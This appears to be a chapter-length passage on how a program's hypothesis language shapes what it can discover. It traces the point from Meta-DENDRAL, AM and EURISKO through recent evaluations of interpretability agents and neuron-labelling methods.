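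Adding a new class of compounds by hand took weeks or months. The team, which included Mitchell, therefore wrote Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about a class from known molecules and their spectra. In each rule, a bond breaks when certain atoms surround it. For example, a rule for amines might be that when a nitrogen atom is joined to a chain of carbons, the bond between the first two carbons breaks.

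The chemists also told the program which breaks to leave out of account. Double and triple bonds stay intact, for instance, and two bonds to the same carbon atom don't break together. Within these limits, Meta-DENDRAL worked out which breaks could explain each peak in the spectra, made a rough search for rules that covered many peaks, and then refined the rules it had found:

1. Drop rules that explain nothing the others don't.
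2. Where several rules explain many of the same peaks, look for one more general rule to replace them, provided that it predicts no extra peaks that are missing from the data.
3. Add a detail to a rule's situation if this removes false predictions without losing any correct ones.
4. Remove a detail if this adds no false predictions.
5. Repeat the first step, because the changes may have made some rules redundant.

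Steps 3 and 4 protect well against a rule that is too broad or too narrow, but not against a rule of the wrong kind. Suppose that two bonds to the same carbon do break together in some compound. No rule can express this, so the peak either stays unexplained or is counted as evidence for some permitted break that yields a fragment of the same weight. In that second case, the refinement steps would refine the wrong rule.

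The restrictions were still useful. Setting up a new class took a few days, and the team published some of the learned rules in a chemistry journal. Lindsay and colleagues wrote that it would be an exaggeration to claim they had done more than scratch the surface of induction. Another advantage was that the chemists had written down the assumptions themselves, so other chemists could read them and object to any of them.

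### AM and its short programs

AM also had a strong bias, but its developer, Douglas Lenat, took several years to work out what it was. The program began with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics (Lenat 1976, *AM*). It had no notion of number or proof. For each concept, AM kept a record with about 25 entries, such as its definition, examples and estimated worth, most of them blank at the start. AM filled in the blanks one at a time. It kept a list of possible tasks, with reasons for each, and repeatedly took on the task with the best reasons.

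A concept's definition was a short program in Lisp, a programming language, that takes an object and returns yes or no. Lenat's later paper *EURISKO* (1983) gives the definition of "set of sets" as an example. In plain English, the program is:

*s* is a set, and every element of *s* is a set.

To generalize this concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the program, which gives "*s* is a list, and every element of *s* is a list". It then treated the new program as the definition of a concept worth examining, created a record for it and searched for examples. Here the result is a sensible concept, a list of lists, but AM had no way to determine that in advance because it was editing code.

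The path to numbers began with equality. AM looked for pairs of sets that were equal and found very few, and one of its heuristics recommends generalizing a test that almost everything fails. A program for the equality of two lists works like this:

- Two empty lists are equal.
- Two non-empty lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the remainders of the lists are equal.

Delete the requirement about first elements. The program now removes an element from each list, over and over, without comparing them, and returns yes only if both lists run out together. It has become a test of whether the lists have the same length. (Deleting the other requirement instead gives "has the same first element", which also makes sense.)

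AM next applied an operation called Canonize, which takes a broad test and a narrow one and looks for a function *f* that translates between them:

*x* has the same length as *y* exactly when *f*(*x*) equals *f*(*y*)

The function it found replaces every element with the same symbol, T. For example, (*a*, *b*, *c*) and (*x*, *y*, *z*) both become (T, T, T). The resulting collections of T's behave like the whole numbers, and Lenat gave them that name. Putting (T, T) together with (T, T, T) amounts to adding 2 and 3.

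From there AM reached multiplication. Another heuristic suggests studying the inverse of any interesting function, and the inverse of multiplication gives a number's divisors. A third suggests looking at whatever produces extreme results, and the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes. AM also looked at the opposite extreme, numbers with unusually many divisors. When it restricted addition to primes, it noticed that the sums covered the even numbers, and so proposed Goldbach's conjecture. It also asked when two primes add up to a third. One of the two must be 2, so the other and the sum are a pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. (Ritchie and Hanna later disputed how much of this AM could have done through its general methods alone.)

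AM then slowed down. It built each new concept from earlier ones, so the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them rarely produced anything useful.

### Lenat's two diagnoses

Lenat at first blamed AM's heuristics. AM started with heuristics suited to sets but never found new ones suited to numbers, so its heuristics became less useful as it moved further from its starting concepts. Lenat thought that if AM could discover mathematical concepts by modifying and combining old ones, it could treat heuristics as another kind of concept and discover them the same way. He began work on this idea in 1976, and it became EURISKO.

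For years, the operations that had worked well for AM on mathematics almost always turned useful heuristics into useless or harmful ones. This failure led to the second diagnosis, in Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), which focused on how AM represented concepts rather than on its heuristics. Lisp grew out of mathematical work on functions, so common mathematical ideas have short definitions in it, and a small change to a short definition often yields another mathematical idea. AM was searching the space of what Lenat called "small Lisp predicates" rather than mathematical concepts, so its success begins to look like a fluke.

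The number of possible definitions grows exponentially with their length. If a language offers ten choices for each symbol, there are 100,000 possible definitions of five symbols, which a program can search, but 10²⁰ of 20 symbols, which is too many to search. A program that edits code more or less blindly will therefore find concepts that have short definitions in its language, whether or not they are important, and miss those that need long ones.

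Each heuristic had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and many of these blocks ran to more than a page. Lenat split the blocks into smaller entries. Many heuristics, for example, printed a message as their last action, so he gave every heuristic a separate entry for final messages and removed that code from the main block. He did the same for other kinds of condition and action until there were dozens of entries and no main blocks remained. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old operations began to produce good heuristics again. EURISKO also learned to add new kinds of entry itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

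Even in the new language, plausible edits could fail. EURISKO once replaced "and" with "or" in the preliminary relevance check of a heuristic that had worked well. The new version passed this check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO discarded it and created several heuristics against such changes, including one that forbids replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

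### How good the evidence for the second diagnosis is

EURISKO was an imperfect test of the idea that the language matters, because over six years Lenat changed the heuristics and the subject matter as well as the language, and he intervened in the runs himself. He concedes that his explanation of the successes and failures is somewhat circular, since he drew his criteria for a suitable subject from those same successes and failures.

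EURISKO's attempts to improve Lisp programs come closest to a controlled comparison. Lenat reports that it succeeded only with functions already split into small entries with known purposes, and not with those written as ordinary blocks of code. Since the program and the subject were the same in both cases, the format most likely explains the difference, although he gives no counts and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

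One of the failures involved a standard way to generalize a condition, which is to delete one of the parts joined by "and". Programmers also use "and" to mean "do this first, then that". In "*x* is a number and *x* is greater than 3", the first part prevents the second from being applied to a word, so deleting it produces an error rather than a broader concept. A program that has only the code cannot distinguish between these two uses of "and".

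Circuit design gave more support. Lenat's group defined a small language for semiconductor devices, with operations such as placing two regions side by side or applying an electric field. EURISKO quickly rediscovered the silicon diode and a standard kind of transistor. Lenat explains this by saying that both were short sentences in that language. It's a good explanation, but it also makes the rediscoveries less impressive, because people who already knew about transistors had chosen the vocabulary. (Lenat counts the war game in which EURISKO won two tournaments as another subject that suited its language.)

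EURISKO added less in mathematics, where AM had done so well. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable heuristics, but Lenat reports no powerful new ones specific to sets or numbers. He suggests that mathematicians had left little to find there, or that his way of organizing the mathematics was too rigid. So a better language for heuristics didn't produce what the first diagnosis had said AM was missing.

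Dietterich (1987), in a mailing-list message titled *Lenat's AM program*, objected that nobody had tested any of these explanations properly. Lenat and Feigenbaum had by then proposed a third, that the programs lacked common-sense knowledge. Dietterich added a fourth. He suspected that AM's operations for creating concepts led to a space so full of interesting mathematics that almost any search would have done well. If so, the heuristics were unimportant, and so was Lisp, because AM rarely edited its code. He cited work by Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose program applied a set of operations by brute force. It found addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other functions without changing the internal code of its starting concepts.

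Shen's result counts against the view that editing Lisp was essential, but it counts less strongly against the broader point about language. Starting concepts and operations for combining them are also a hypothesis language, and Shen's happened to place arithmetic within a few steps of the start. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) similarly observes that multiplication was one step from AM's starting point and divisors were five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. There is therefore good evidence that AM's starting language put its discoveries within easy reach, but much weaker evidence about whether this was due to Lisp, the operations or the choice of starting concepts.

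### What a language needs if discoveries are to build on one another

Kenneth Haase studied these questions at MIT by rebuilding EURISKO as a program called Cyrano. He accepted Lenat and Brown's diagnosis but thought it incomplete. They had explained why small changes to AM's first concepts made sense. But a discovery system keeps adding to its vocabulary, so small changes to the concepts it invents must make sense too.

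The size of the search makes this hard. Suppose a program starts with 100 concepts and has one way of combining any two of them. The first round has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible combinations. If the program keeps them all, the second round has about 100 million. The program therefore has to choose which new concepts to keep, and Haase considers this choice the most important part of AM's work. Once AM had defined numbers, it could find patterns in them. An exhaustive search would have produced the definition of divisors somewhere in a long list, with nothing to distinguish it from the other entries.

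Haase asks three things of a language for discovery:

- Small changes to an expression should usually give another meaningful expression. He calls this tightness.
- When the program notices a pattern, it should record the pattern openly as a new concept, so that later steps can use it.
- The new concepts should be of a kind that the same program can work on again.

One of AM's heuristics meets all three. If some but not most examples of one interesting concept are also examples of another, it defines a new concept for the overlap. AM can then treat the overlap like any other concept: examine it, restrict other operations to it or compare it with a third concept. According to Haase (1987), in a working paper also called *Discovery Systems*, AM used this heuristic to reach the primes, by noticing that some numbers factor only into pairs. In Lenat's account, AM instead looked for numbers with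 the fewest divisors.

Canonize, which gave AM its numbers, fails the second and third requirements. The test for equal length groups lists by their number of elements. AM used this grouping but never recorded it, and kept only one representative of each group, such as (T, T, T), with no internal structure left to study. Canonize could also detect only the few groupings that result from simple changes to lists, such as deleting or reordering elements. AM used it only once, for its most important step, because Canonize had nothing more to work on after AM moved from lists to numbers.

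Cyrano would instead record each group as a concept, for example "all lists with five elements". It could then look for groupings among these concepts, and might arrive at the arithmetic of remainders the way AM arrived at numbers. This was still a plan when Haase wrote. An early version of Cyrano, close to EURISKO in design, had reproduced about half of AM's reported results, but the improved version was unfinished. Haase's requirements explain why AM's most productive step was a dead end, but he had not yet shown that a program that met them would go further.

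### The language of an interpretability agent

MAIA and its successors write in English, which can express all 256 concepts in the example and far more, so their language seems to place few limits on the hypotheses they can state. By Mitchell's argument they must still have a bias, because an agent that settles on a label after a few dozen images has preferred that label to countless others that fit the same images. Most of that bias must therefore lie in which labels the agent tries first.

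Some of what shapes an agent's hypotheses is visible in the prompt, such as MAIA's sample label. The rest comes from the language model's training, and no document lists it the way DENDRAL's chemists listed their unstable structures. Lenat's point about length suggests that asking for a short label may also restrict the hypotheses an agent offers. "Bow tie" takes two words, but a neuron that responds to some combination of curve, contrast and position may need a paragraph. An agent asked for a short label is unlikely to produce that description, even though English could express it.

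Other agents have tighter formats, such as HYVE's list of one role per component. If two components do a job only in combination, the list has no natural place to record that, and the agent may well give each a plausible role of its own. To check for this, a reader can look at the output format before reading the explanation and ask what the agent would have written if the true answer had been "these two only work together" or "nothing in particular".

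Haase's third requirement can also be applied to interpretability agents. AM could run any definition it had created on a new object and build further definitions from it. An agent can reuse a label to some extent, for example by putting it into a prompt for new test images. But the labels of ten neurons don't combine into a prediction of what the ten do together, so a long list of labelled neurons may be no closer to an explanation of the network than a single label.

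A researcher can test an agent's explanation by writing down a rival of a different form that fits every experiment in the log, then running the neuron on a picture for which the two predict different responses. In the bow-tie example, the rival to "bow tie" might be "bow tie or outdoors", and the picture would be an outdoor scene with no bow tie. An agent that only adds bow ties to pictures and removes them may never try such a picture, since "bow tie" gives it no reason to test outdoor scenes.

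## What explanations written in English leave out

Interpretability agents that write in English tend to propose concepts with familiar names. They also give each unit one short label, based largely on the inputs that activate it most. These habits do little harm if the unit detects a familiar concept, such as bow ties. To find out how much harm they do in other cases, researchers have tested agents on functions whose definitions the researchers knew, and tested labels on text that the labeller never saw.

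### Functions with known definitions

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, wrote 2,275 small functions that imitate things a unit might do. There were four kinds:

- **Numbers:** for example, a function that returns the absolute value of *x*, sometimes with noise or with random values over part of the range.
- **Strings:** for example, reversing a word and then replacing a letter.
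- **Concepts:** a score near 1 for words associated with a concept such as road transport, or with either of two concepts.
- **Relations:** for example, from a country to its capital, sometimes with an exception such as South America.

The agent could only send inputs to a function and read the outputs. It then described the function in English and, for functions on numbers and strings, also wrote code. The team ran the code on test inputs. To score the English, they gave another language model the description and three examples, only one of which matched the function, and asked it to pick the match. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

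GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested as the agent. For concepts and relations, it also received ten ready-made inputs, two of them relevant, either before its experiments or instead of them.

| Functions | Scored on | Experiments only | Ready-made inputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 33% | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 23% | – | – |
| Strings | English | 82% | – | – |
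| Concepts | English | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relations | English | 78% | 74% | 92% |

The two rows for strings cover the same functions. An English description with wrong details can still be good enough to pick one example out of three, whereas code has to produce the exact output. Coding mistakes may explain some of the gap, but the English scoring is clearly lenient.

When the agent chose its own inputs for the functions in the concepts row, it tended to start with familiar words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving the agent two relevant examples solved most of this problem, and further experiments did not improve the score. The agent also missed small exceptions, such as a group of countries for which the function returned no capital.

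One transcript shows how a label can end up too broad. GPT-4 found that "car", "bus" and "motorcycle" all scored above 0.95, and that "train" scored 0.13. It then reported that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles, which includes trains. The correct answer was road transport.

In another transcript, the function stayed near 9.7 up to about *x* = 3 and then dropped to 0.7 by about *x* = 8. GPT-4 measured 8.05 at *x* = 5 but reported that the drop came between −6 and 0. Its code therefore returns 0.7 at *x* = 5, so rerunning the code on the inputs in the log would have exposed the mistake.

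Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure is now out of date. Two years later, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, gave 19 newer models a similar task with 96 hidden functions. OpenAI's o3 did best, with over 70% accuracy on most of the easy ones but an average below 40% on some of the hard ones. Current models are stronger still. But the phrase "ground transportation" is just as inexact when a better model writes it, and a reader still has to compare it with the score for "train".

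### Errors in the labels of real neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2's neurons. It sampled 300 neurons from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8, so the labels it tested were supposed to be good.

The first test was whether a neuron activates on all text that fits its label and on no other text. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each label, and the team put them into sentences and ran the neuron on them. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and checked whether these fitted the label. On average:

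- The neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fitted its label, so 36% were false positives.
- Only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted its label, so the label missed the other half.

GPT-4 labeled one neuron "days of the week", but the neuron activated on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. GPT-4 labeled another neuron "color-related words", but that neuron activated on "violet" and "pink" and not on "magenta". In both cases GPT-4 named a familiar category when the neuron responded to only part of it.

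The second test was causal and used activation patching. Suppose a neuron carries the concept of a year, and the model is completing "The year after 2023 is". Replacing the neuron's activity with its activity on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The team ran tests of this kind on groups of neurons with similar labels, using tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than the neurons whose activity best tracked the relevant words.

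Swapping all the neurons in a layer changed the answers, especially in the first layer, so the concepts were present. But the team found no task on which a single neuron was enough. Part of the failure therefore comes from using neurons as units, which better English wouldn't have fixed.

Labels written in English can also be too vague for anyone to tell what they predict. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain "related to", and similar wording in the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" makes it unclear whether mozzarella counts. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether question marks count. The team removed ambiguous sentences from the first test, so the error rates above exclude cases in which the label was too vague to judge.

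### Units that respond to several things

If a neuron responds to both bow ties and outdoor scenes, a single short label must either leave one of them out or be so broad that it covers things the neuron doesn't respond to. The obvious fix is to allow several labels.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that gives every unit five labels. PRISM collects about 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorts them by meaning into five groups, and has a language model label each group. OpenAI had described one GPT-2 neuron as "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to a single concept. PRISM's labels for that neuron include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

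The researchers checked the labels by measuring how often text written to fit a label activated the neuron more than ordinary text did, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Labels | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 85% | 65% |
| Taken at random from other neurons | 65% | 52% |

PRISM's labels beat the random ones on both measures, but a typical PRISM label did only as well as the best of five labels taken from other neurons. Some labels in a list of five are therefore likely to be weak, and the best label's score is a poor guide to the rest.

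Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of labels vary. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o drafts broad descriptions from the passages that activate the neuron most.
2. It splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #".
3. Software groups conditions that have similar wording or meaning, and keeps one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each of these up to five times, keeping the version that best predicts the neuron's activity.

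NeuronScope produced an average of two to two and a half labels per neuron in two of the models it studied, and about five in the third, Llama-3.1-8B. Rewriting the labels in step 4 raised the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. These gains are relative to the same labels before rewriting, so they show that feedback from the neuron helps, but not that several labels predict better than one.

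The number of labels is also hard to interpret, because step 3 groups GPT-4o's sentences rather than the passages that activated the neuron. One neuron in Llama received three labels: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world. Each category contains the one before it, so these aren't three separate meanings. If the neuron does respond to any town, the first two labels add only a hint about how strongly it responds. Otherwise, the list predicts activity on "Paris" that won't occur. The first draft for another neuron mentioned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final labels did.

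In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe InterpAgent, which keeps several candidate labels for a feature and compares them. It tests each label on 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then ranks the labels on seven measures and rewrites them to fix their weakest points. If two labels with different meanings both score well and neither is clearly better, InterpAgent reports both.

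For one feature, the original label was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. All four rewritten versions added that the text was informal French. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" finished close together, so InterpAgent flagged the feature as having several meanings. A near tie can also mean that both labels are poor. A researcher could check by testing the feature on medical prose without equations and on code unrelated to medicine.

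The overall results are weaker evidence for rewriting labels than the French example is. Each feature had one original label and up to four rewritten ones. With four, a rewritten label would rank first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. A rewritten label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Stricter languages

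Several groups have instead replaced English with something more exact. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a notation after looking through thousands of SAE features for recurring patterns. Its basic terms are an exact string (a "symbol"), any form of a word (a "lexeme") and any member of a category (a "field"). A description can put these in sequence, join them with "or", or restrict them to a context such as politics.

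For example, one feature activates on variants of "expected to", which the notation expresses as the lexeme "expect" followed by the symbol "to". The English label also included the claim that the phrase indicates anticipation. This claim led a participant in the team's user study to wrongly think the feature would stay inactive on a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means.

The stricter descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones, and their median length was 41 characters, against 139 for one of the two English methods. They were also more repeatable. Given different samples of text for the same feature, the labeller produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, against 12.2% and 0% with the English methods. In a user study, 24 AI experts predicted a feature's behavior at least as well from the stricter descriptions as from English ones on 9 of 12 features.

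The notation can also be too terse. The field "musician" describes a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would activate it too. For features with many unrelated triggers, the notation becomes a long list of symbols. A person or a model still has to judge whether a word belongs to a field, so the notation removes only part of the vagueness.

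A program removes that judgment, because a computer can run it. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a Python program for every attention head in four models. Each program takes a sentence and predicts how much weight the head gives to each earlier word. The score is the overlap between the predicted and actual weights:

overlap = (sum of the smaller weight in each pair) / (sum of the larger weight in each pair)

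If a head divides its attention 0.9 and 0.1 between two words, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

The team then matched each head with the best program in the collection, even if that program was written for a different head. In the small model TinyLlama, this raised the average overlap from 0.28 to 0.67, and the program written for a head was almost never the best match. Choosing from a large collection always helps somewhat, but a gain of this size suggests that the language model's first hypothesis about a head was often poor.

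Unlike an English explanation, a program can also be tested inside the model. Hayes and colleagues did this by replacing heads' own weights with those from programs. With 25% of the heads replaced, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by as little as 16%. With 30–40% replaced, the model still did about as well on multiple-choice questions.

This result should be compared with the effect of switching the same heads off. In TinyLlama, switching them off did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone. Many of these heads put nearly all their attention on the first word, and removing them barely affects the model. The test therefore provides little evidence about the programs that fit best, and is informative only for heads that affect the model more. Even for those heads, a program describes where the head attends but not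 what information it moves.

RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, can describe a whole network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate the entire network exactly into a program in a dialect of RASP, which they can do if a simple linear step can stand in for the network's rescaling step. This program is far too long to read, so they remove every part that makes little difference and accept the result if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

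With small models trained on formal tasks, this often produced a short, readable program, such as one that finds the most common symbol by computing each symbol's share of the input. It worked on models that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training and failed on the rest. The failures may mean that some networks don't contain a short program, and a tidy explanation of such a network should make a reader suspicious.

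Researchers also use RASP in the other direction, to build networks whose correct explanation they know. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how they compile a RASP program into a transformer. But the programs are hard to write, and the resulting networks often have more layers than they need and use all-or-nothing attention, unlike networks trained on data.

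A causal model specifies the intermediate steps of a computation and the part of the network that holds the result of each one. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one part of it holds the sum of the first two. She runs the network on 1 + 1 + 1, but replaces that part's activity with the activity it had on 2 + 3 + 4. If she is right, the answer should be 6, because the part now holds 5 and the network still adds the last 1. If the part holds the sum of the last two numbers instead, the answer should be 8. If it plays no role, the answer should stay at 3.

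The causal test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* needs a task that the network already does perfectly and a researcher who has thought of the right intermediate step. A part of the network that does something else on other tasks could still pass the test.

| Language | How to test an explanation | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| English | Judge which inputs fit and run the unit on them | Exact limits |
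| Semantic regex | The same, with less to judge | Patterns the notation doesn't provide for |
| Python program | Run it beside the unit, or in its place | Meanings that are hard to code |
| RASP | Compare its answers with the whole network's | So far, anything beyond small models and formal tasks |
| Causal model | Swap activity between inputs and predict the answer | Anything outside the chosen task and steps |

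### One feature, three explanations

Boggust and colleagues studied a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m." An English label for it was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". The semantic regex was more precise: the field "time" followed by the symbol "p.m." A simple program for the same feature might look for a number from 1 to 12, optional minutes, a space and "p.m.":

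```python
import re

def active(text):
    pattern = r"\b(1[0-2]|[1-9])(:[0-5][0-9])? p\.m\."
    return re.search(pattern, text) is not None
```

The three agree on the obvious case and disagree on others.

| Text | English label | Semantic regex | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7:30 p.m." | Active | Active | Active |
| "eight in the evening" | Unclear | Inactive | Inactive |
| "7:30 PM" | Probably active | Unclear | Inactive |
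| "seven p.m." | Active | Active | Inactive |
| "the bus 7 p.m. timetable" | Unclear | Inactive | Active |

One participant in the user study took the English label "eight in the evening" to mean any time in the evening, and left "p.m." out of the test phrases. All the participants who saw the semantic regex included "p.m."

The most useful text to run through the network is "seven p.m.", because the program makes a different prediction from the other two explanations. If the feature activates, the program is too narrow and needs number words. If it stays inactive, the feature may depend on digits, and the other two explanations are too broad. The bus timetable tests whether the program is too broad, since it can't distinguish a time from a route number.

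Someone who receives only an English label can have a language model turn it into a program, then look for inputs on which the program and the label seem to disagree. Writing the program requires deciding how to treat capitals, number words and spacing, which the English left open. Running the network on these inputs can settle each choice.

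## Checking whose discovery it was

In *Evaluating AM* (1978), a chapter of his thesis, Lenat credits AM with a new idea only if neither he nor the person using the program already knew it. Otherwise, his heuristics or the user's hints might have led AM to the idea unintentionally. For an agent built on a language model, the standard must also require that the answer wasn't in the model's training data.

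Lenat thought two of AM's ideas met his standard. The first was the set of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM defined these numbers, factored them into primes and found a regularity. Lenat then worked out a small theory about them by hand, and later learned that the mathematician Ramanujan had published the same definition and regularity in 1915. In a passage marked for omission from the 1978 version, Lenat admits that he disliked AM spending so much time on these numbers, because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. That is fairly good evidence that he didn't steer AM towards the numbers with many divisors.

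The second idea applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry. Any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes in degrees are each 0, 1 or a prime below 180. This is because pairs of primes add up to the even numbers, and every odd number is next to an even one. Lenat called this "cute". He also wrote that the best examples of AM's work were fully developed only when a person took them over.

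### The case against AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, used AM to illustrate a wider problem, that researchers were building impressive programs without making clear what the programs did. Their complaints included these:

- The published rules were too vague for anyone to tell how they worked.
- The description of the program didn't match the code.
- The user might have influenced the results.
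- Lenat read AM's output generously.

Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, before the critique appeared in print. He strongly agreed with its moral and only wished that the critics had chosen someone else's program to dissect. He also conceded many details. For example, the critics had asked how a rule could begin with "After trying to...", which depends on what other rules had done. Lenat explained that AM ran its rules in order, then ran them all again, and kept a detailed record that was available to every rule. They had also asked about the rules that suggest new tasks. Lenat said that AM ran these whenever its best task fell below a certain priority, and that their place in the program had changed from month to month.

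Lenat conceded "some sloppiness" but pointed out that on these points the critics had guessed correctly what the program really did, so his description couldn't have been too bad. This is a weak defence, because a reader who has only the description can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

The discrepancy in the number of rules was more serious. The thesis describes 243, but Lenat said the code contained about 150, some of them very big, because he had often written several rules that worked together as one block. He maintained that the program's overall control was as simple as he had reported, and that only the rules were complicated. But combining rules made it hard to trace a discovery to the ones that had produced it. In *Evaluating AM*, Lenat says that recording each use of a heuristic and what eventually came of it would be a nice experiment, but that he couldn't easily do this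 because the heuristics were interwoven in the code.

Lenat also experimented with removing other parts of the program, which showed more about what he had supplied. When he took out the concept of equality, AM never reached numbers. When he gave every concept the same starting worth, AM did noticeably worse but still worked. It also reached multiplication and the primes by several independent routes. So AM didn't depend much on Lenat's fine tuning, but its most important step required one concept he had supplied.

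Lenat said that every discovery in the thesis came from "totally unguided" runs, and that the best possible user guidance only made AM two or three times faster. If so, hints during a run can't explain the results, but a person can contribute in other ways. Haase objects that after AM had turned lists into rows of T's, Lenat connected its concept, "Bags-of-Ts", with the idea of number by naming it "Numbers". Haase concedes that this complaint might be merely philosophical. The rows of T's did behave like numbers, whatever anyone called them. But "AM discovered numbers" sounds like a larger achievement than "AM found a function that replaces every element of a list with a T", and only the second describes what the program did at that step.

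Lenat also claimed more for AM in public than in his thesis. In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), he wrote that AM rediscovers "hundreds of common concepts" in an hour. According to his thesis, AM defined about 200 new concepts, of which about 130 were worth exploring, and about two dozen of those were significant. The other 60 or 70 were "real losers". One of these checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, "True" or "False", into an unrelated set. The public figure is therefore accurate only if it includes concepts that no mathematician would call common.

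Years later, Ritchie (1991) observed in *Learning from am* that very little work had built on AM's apparent breakthrough. Dietterich, who had objected that the explanations of AM's success were untested, called the program a "methodological failure" for that reason.

### EURISKO's fleets

Lenat was more precise about the credit for EURISKO's best-known success, in the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than 100 pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. EURISKO's fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

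Before EURISKO began, people entered 146 concepts by hand, covering topics such as weapons, armour and types of damage. Lenat also gave the program a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated that a fleet of roughly this kind was the best possible, and most other players brought one.

EURISKO altered this fleet, at first randomly, and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser, turned the differences into possible design rules, and tested the rules in further battles. Over the course of 1,300 hours of computing, it shifted to a larger number of smaller ships with heavier armour. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost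 only 5. But EURISKO still had 81 ships against the opponent's 15, and after five exchanges the opponent had none.

EURISKO found one of its strangest designs by accident. In one simulation, the only survivor on the losing side was a lifeboat so small and agile that no enemy weapon could hit it. The program made it a rule to include such a ship, then looked for a ship that could destroy it, in case an opponent used one too.

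Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. At that rate, 1,300 hours would include roughly a hundred reviews. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone. The percentages can only be a rough guess, because he reports no run without his reviews for comparison. His account of who did what is more useful. EURISKO produced all of the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them. Lenat recognised the rest, and occasionally caught errors that would have wasted a lot of the program's time.

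Experienced players at the tournament jeered at the fleet, which suggests that few of them would have designed it. But the fleet that came second in 1981 was similar, if less extreme, so other entrants could come up with the general idea.

Lenat also made clear that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules of the game, and that few of its findings would apply to real ships. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. A more general design rule, to prefer nearly extreme designs, still applied under the new rules and helped EURISKO design its 1982 fleet.

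### What the recovered code can settle

For about 40 years, hardly anyone could check these accounts against the programs. AM had been available to Lenat's colleagues at Stanford, but he kept EURISKO's code to himself and later said that he had no copy of either program. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes finding the code in late 2023, after Lenat's death, by searching for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis. AM's files were in a public archive of old Stanford computer files, along with EURISKO and some files related to Traveller. A password had protected the files during Lenat's lifetime.

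White_Flame reports that another user got EURISKO working in a current version of its programming language "with almost no changes". Anyone can now read its heuristics and compare them with the published descriptions, which Ritchie and Hanna couldn't do.

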